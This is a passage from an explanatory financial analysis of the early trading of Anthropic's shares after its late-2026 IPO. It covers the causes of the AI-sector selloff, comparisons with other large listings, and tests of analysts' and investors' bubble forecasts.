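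The next day the price came within five cents of $83 before closing at $88.91. It first fell below the offer price on Tuesday 24 November. On Wednesday it reached its low of $73.85, but it recovered before the close and then rose every day. 快科技's *Anthropic上演大反转* (2026) reports a record close of $121.04 on 3 December. Deutscher (2026), in *Nvidia, OpenAI earnings revelations send tech stocks lower*, reports that the price rose another 4% on 4 December, which implies a price of about $126.

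In the table, figures marked "about" are calculations from reported percentage changes.

| Date | Anthropic's close | Change | Other technology shares that day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 November | $97.17 | +17% on the offer price | Nasdaq Composite −2.3% |
| 20 November | $88.91 | −8.5% | Nasdaq Composite −5.3%, chip index −10.7% |
| 23 November | about $87.60 | about −1.5% | Nasdaq 100 up about 6%, Nvidia up nearly 30% |
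| 24 November | about $81.90 | about −6.5% | Nvidia and others fell |
| 25 November | about $82.80 | about +1% | AI infrastructure shares fell |
| 27 November | $91.88 | +11.0% | Nasdaq Composite +2.3% |
| 30 November | $106.45 | +15.9% | Nasdaq Composite +1.5% |
| 4 December | about $126 | about +4% | Nvidia −8%, CoreWeave −12% |

Anthropic was not a very good proxy for the AI sector, although Reuters' *Anthropic breaks below US$83 IPO price as debut rally unravels* (2026) described it as one. Its shares fell on 23 November while other AI shares rose sharply, and rose on 25 November and 4 December while the others fell.

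The small number of tradable shares probably exaggerated the price swings. At most 1.44 billion of Anthropic's 13.4 billion shares could trade in these weeks. About 2.3 billion changed hands in the first ten sessions, so each tradable share was sold 1.6 times on average. At a company like Apple, that much turnover takes well over a year. 快科技 puts the average price across all these trades at about $96, so most people who had bought since the listing were in profit by 30 November.

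Index funds also helped. MSCI, whose indexes many funds copy, added Anthropic at the close on 30 November, and Nasdaq will add it to the Nasdaq 100 on 21 December. The analytics firm Intropic told Reuters that index funds could buy up to 30% of the shares in the offering by the end of the year. Anthropic's two largest daily gains came in the last two sessions before MSCI's change took effect. The Nasdaq rose far less on those days, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Stock Gains 10.98% as U.S. Indexes Rise Friday* (2026) and *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026). Traders who knew that the funds had to buy may well have bought before them.

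### How other large listings began

Anthropic's shares gained 17% on their first day, close to the long-run American average of nearly a fifth. SpaceX gained about 44% in its first five days in June, then took about a month to fall below its offer price. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*, reports that Facebook fell below its offer price on its second trading day in 2012. Anthropic took four trading days to fall below its offer price of $83, but was back above it by the end of that week.

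The first weeks of a large listing are a poor guide to its later performance. Alibaba gained 38% on its first day in 2014 but traded slightly below its offer price a year later. The chip designer Arm gained 25% on its first day in 2023 and traded at more than double its offer price a year later. Uber fell on its first day in 2019 and kept falling.

Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook said that large IPOs have usually brought only modest returns in their first year, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026). Jay Ritter's *The Long-Run Performance of Initial Public Offerings* (1991) gives firmer evidence for IPOs in general. Ritter followed 1,526 companies that listed between 1975 and 1984. Investors who bought at the end of the first day and held for three years ended up with 83 cents for every dollar they would have had from similar companies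 already on the market. In his later records, the poor results come mostly from small companies with little revenue. That is somewhat reassuring for Anthropic's buyers, but very few companies of any size have listed at such a high price relative to their sales.

### What pulled AI shares down

Nvidia's shares reached a record on 6 October. Bomey (2026) reports in *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* that by 20 November they had lost 47.5%, while the Nasdaq Composite had lost 17.9% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, 11.6%. These losses included a sharp drop on 5 November, but the week of Anthropic's debut was worse. According to 华尔街见闻's *英伟达暴跌14%，Anthropic IPO次日险破发，AI交易雪崩，纳指跌超5%* (2026), the Nasdaq fell by about 10% that week, its worst week since March 2020, and lost the last of its gains for the year.

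Commentators blamed the losses on interest rates, disappointing AI revenue, the midterm elections and a scandal at Nvidia. These causes would produce different patterns of losses, so the actual pattern helps to distinguish between them.

Higher interest rates raise the return that investors demand from shares. This lowers the share prices of fast-growing companies most, because their profits lie furthest in the future. In the first section's example, if the required return rose from 8% to 8.5%, the $25 share, whose payments grow by 4% a year, would lose 11% of its value, and the $50 share, whose payments grow by 6%, would lose 20%. The Nasdaq could therefore fall much further than the S&P 500 without anybody changing their mind about AI. The Dow Jones index, which depends less on technology, also lost about 8% in the week of the debut, so something broader than AI must have contributed to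 the fall. 华尔街见闻 mentions expected rate rises by the Federal Reserve and forced selling, in which investors who have lost money on one crowded bet sell other things to cover their losses.

Nvidia's shares rose by nearly 30% on 23 November, when the company reinstated Jensen Huang, the chief executive who had left during the board's investigation. Rates can't explain that rise, which recovered about a third of what the shares had lost since 6 October. Much of the fall was evidently due to concern about who would run the company. Nvidia also faced an SEC inquiry into possible accounting issues, and its shares fell by almost 8% on 4 December after reports that it would probably file its quarterly accounts late.

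Voters backed limits on new data centers in the midterm elections, and those limits were bad for companies selling chips. But fewer new data centers would make the glut that Griffin described less likely and would help anyone who already owns computing capacity. The vote came four weeks after Nvidia's peak, so it could not have started the fall.

The evidence on AI revenue is mixed. Nvidia's quarterly revenue more than doubled to nearly $116 billion, but 24/7 Wall St.'s *Nvidia's revenue doubled to $116 billion and shares still fell 2.9%* (2026) shows that investors sold anyway. The company also raised its forecast for 2027, so its customers had not stopped buying. Investors doubted whether those customers would earn enough from the chips, and OpenAI's stalled revenue made that doubt more reasonable. Deutscher cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that demand was slowing among businesses and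 consumers, and says OpenAI had cut its fundraising target from $30 billion to $20 billion. A person familiar with OpenAI told CNBC that the company still considered the broader trend strong.

On 4 December, shares in companies that rent out AI chips fell by 11% or 12%, while Anthropic's rose. Deutscher suggests that investors saw OpenAI's smaller fundraising as good for Anthropic. This explanation fits the months in which revenue growth alternated between the two companies, but upcoming purchases by index funds may explain the rise just as well.

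Of these causes, only the doubts about revenue bear directly on the warnings. A higher interest rate or a missing chief executive would hurt even fairly priced shares. Griffin's defenders could answer that expensive shares fall further on any bad news, and the reaction to Nvidia's excellent quarter gives that argument some support.

Duprey (2026), in *Anthropic Just Wiped Out Nearly $500 Billion in Market Value*, blamed Anthropic's own fall on its two classes of shares, its lack of profit and rising bond yields. Investors could read about the share classes and the lack of profit from October, and the price then rose by more than half without either changing. Both may be good reasons to pay less for Anthropic, but they can't explain why the price suddenly fell on 24 November.

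### Opinions around the debut

Gary Gensler, an MIT economist who used to head the SEC, told CNN in the week of the listing that "it's already a bubble." According to Landymore, Gensler reasoned that companies were spending, by some estimates, $800 billion a year on AI infrastructure, and that in his reading of history such investment in a new technology reaches a plateau and then shrinks. He expected a mild recession or something worse to follow, but could not say when.

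Gensler's argument is mainly about spending, and a drop in spending would not by itself prove that share prices were too high. A drop would hurt Nvidia first, since Nvidia sells the equipment. Nvidia's raised forecast suggests that spending was not falling in November, though companies can cut their plans quickly.

David Yoffie, a professor at Harvard Business School, told *The Washington Post* that no company had ever grown so big so fast and that expectations of further growth would be "off the charts". He did not call the price a bubble. His point is easier to check than Gensler's, because a company can grow quickly and still disappoint investors who expected more, as Anthropic did in October.

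Two investors had doubts about the price itself. Will Hobbs of Brooks Macdonald thought it was too high and told Krudy that there were too many unknowns, including the size of the market and how well Anthropic could defend its position in it. Ken Fisher advised waiting. Anyone who paid $111.50 at the opening would have done much better to wait, because the shares were a third cheaper within four trading days. Investors who could get shares at $83 would have gained by waiting only if they bought during a few sessions in late November. Fisher had a longer wait in mind, so his advice may yet prove right.

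The brokers Canaccord, Oppenheimer and Wedbush began covering the company as its shares were falling below $83. All three were positive, with target prices of up to $150. *Anthropic Just Rallied 34% in a Week* (Moadel, 2026) reported that by 2 December 14 of 17 analysts recommended buying, three recommended holding and the average target was $131.09. This is a weaker endorsement than it seems, because analysts recommend buying more than half of large American companies and selling very few. By 4 December the price was also within about 4% of the average target. Peter Andersen of Andersen Capital Management had told Reuters, with the price near $83, that the IPO was probably overpriced and this was "the real price discovery", but within two weeks the shares had risen by about 50%.

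### Why the share price settles so little

Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that Anthropic's shares are in a bubble. Shares in a bubble often keep rising for months, so they might have a 50% chance of being higher after two weeks, compared with 55% for fairly priced shares. If the price rises, the probability of a bubble drops from 50% to about 48%. If the price falls, the probability increases to about 53%. Each result is nearly as likely with a bubble as without one, so neither should change anyone's mind much.

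A large fall can also mislead. In September 2012 Facebook's shares closed at $17.73, less than half their offer price of $38, and many people concluded that the IPO had been a bubble. The shares passed $38 again the following summer, and by the end of 2025 they were worth about 17 times the offer price. A 40% fall is a useful test for a bubble in a whole industry, where the troubles of individual companies partly cancel out, but it gives more false alarms for a single company.

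A rising price can even make a crash easier. From $126, a fall of 40% would take Anthropic to about $76, which is more than some buyers paid on 25 November. On the previous section's assumptions about margins and returns, a buyer at $73.85 needed Anthropic's revenue to grow by about 21% a year for ten years, and a buyer at $126 needs about 28%. Anthropic published no quarterly results between the dates of those two prices. Investors may have learned something else that justified the difference, but it is hard to believe that both prices were good estimates of the company's future.

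### Testing the forecasts

Tom Ruggie's interview, in which he forecast 12 to 18 strong months, came out on 7 October, the day after Nvidia's peak. By 20 November the Nasdaq had fallen nearly 18%. Ruggie had allowed for setbacks and his forecast has at least ten months left, but the index needed to rise 22% from that level to recover the loss.

The feeding frenzy Ruggie predicted has arrived only in part. Investors ordered far more of Anthropic's stock than they could get, then traded it heavily. But Ruggie expected the listings to lift AI companies in general, and other AI shares fell at first. Mark Hackett, chief market strategist at Nationwide, attributed their fall to Anthropic's slide from its opening price. The rush of smaller companies to list has not come either. Anthropic's closest rival, OpenAI, which plans to go public in 2027, was struggling to raise private money at a reduced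 valuation of $1.25 trillion. Ruggie's prediction will look better if OpenAI and dozens of other companies list successfully in 2027.

Ken Griffin's forecast is harder to test because he gave no date. A fair deadline is October 2028, two years after he spoke, the period Greenwood and his coauthors allow for a crash. If AI shares as a group have not fallen by 40% by then, that should count against him. Nvidia's own shares had fallen by more than 40% at one point in November, but the rise on 23 November left them about 32% below their peak.

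Griffin expected rents for AI chips to collapse once supply caught up, and doubted that chips would earn money into their seventh or eighth year. If the data centers companies ordered in 2026 open in 2028 and 2029 and rents still cover the cost of the chips, his main argument will have failed, even if share prices have crashed for some other reason. By early December there was no sign of a glut. He was closer to right about corporate customers, since slower demand from businesses was one of the reported reasons OpenAI missed its target. Investors had also started to distinguish between AI companies, as he said they would, and Anthropic benefited.

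Nvidia's shares fell, as Michael Burry had bet they would, but that didn't stop Anthropic from listing. He had added to his bets against Nvidia about a week before its peak, so he was probably well ahead by 20 November if he had kept them. He had argued that AI companies would waste capital and that their equipment would lose value faster than their accounts showed. Nvidia's troubles with its chief executive and its regulator don't support that argument, even if they made his bets profitable.

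Anthropic's IPO was too small to explain the stock market's fall in the week of its debut, so that fall does not bear out Ben Inker's warning that new shares would overwhelm buyers. The IPO, the largest on record, raised $93.5 billion during the S&P 500's worst week since April 2025. A fall of 8.6% across an American market worth about $77 trillion is a loss of $6.6 trillion, some 70 times as much. Most of the supply that worried Inker had not yet reached the market. Another 303 million Anthropic shares become free to trade on 15 December, roughly as many as Intropic expected index funds to buy by the end of the year.
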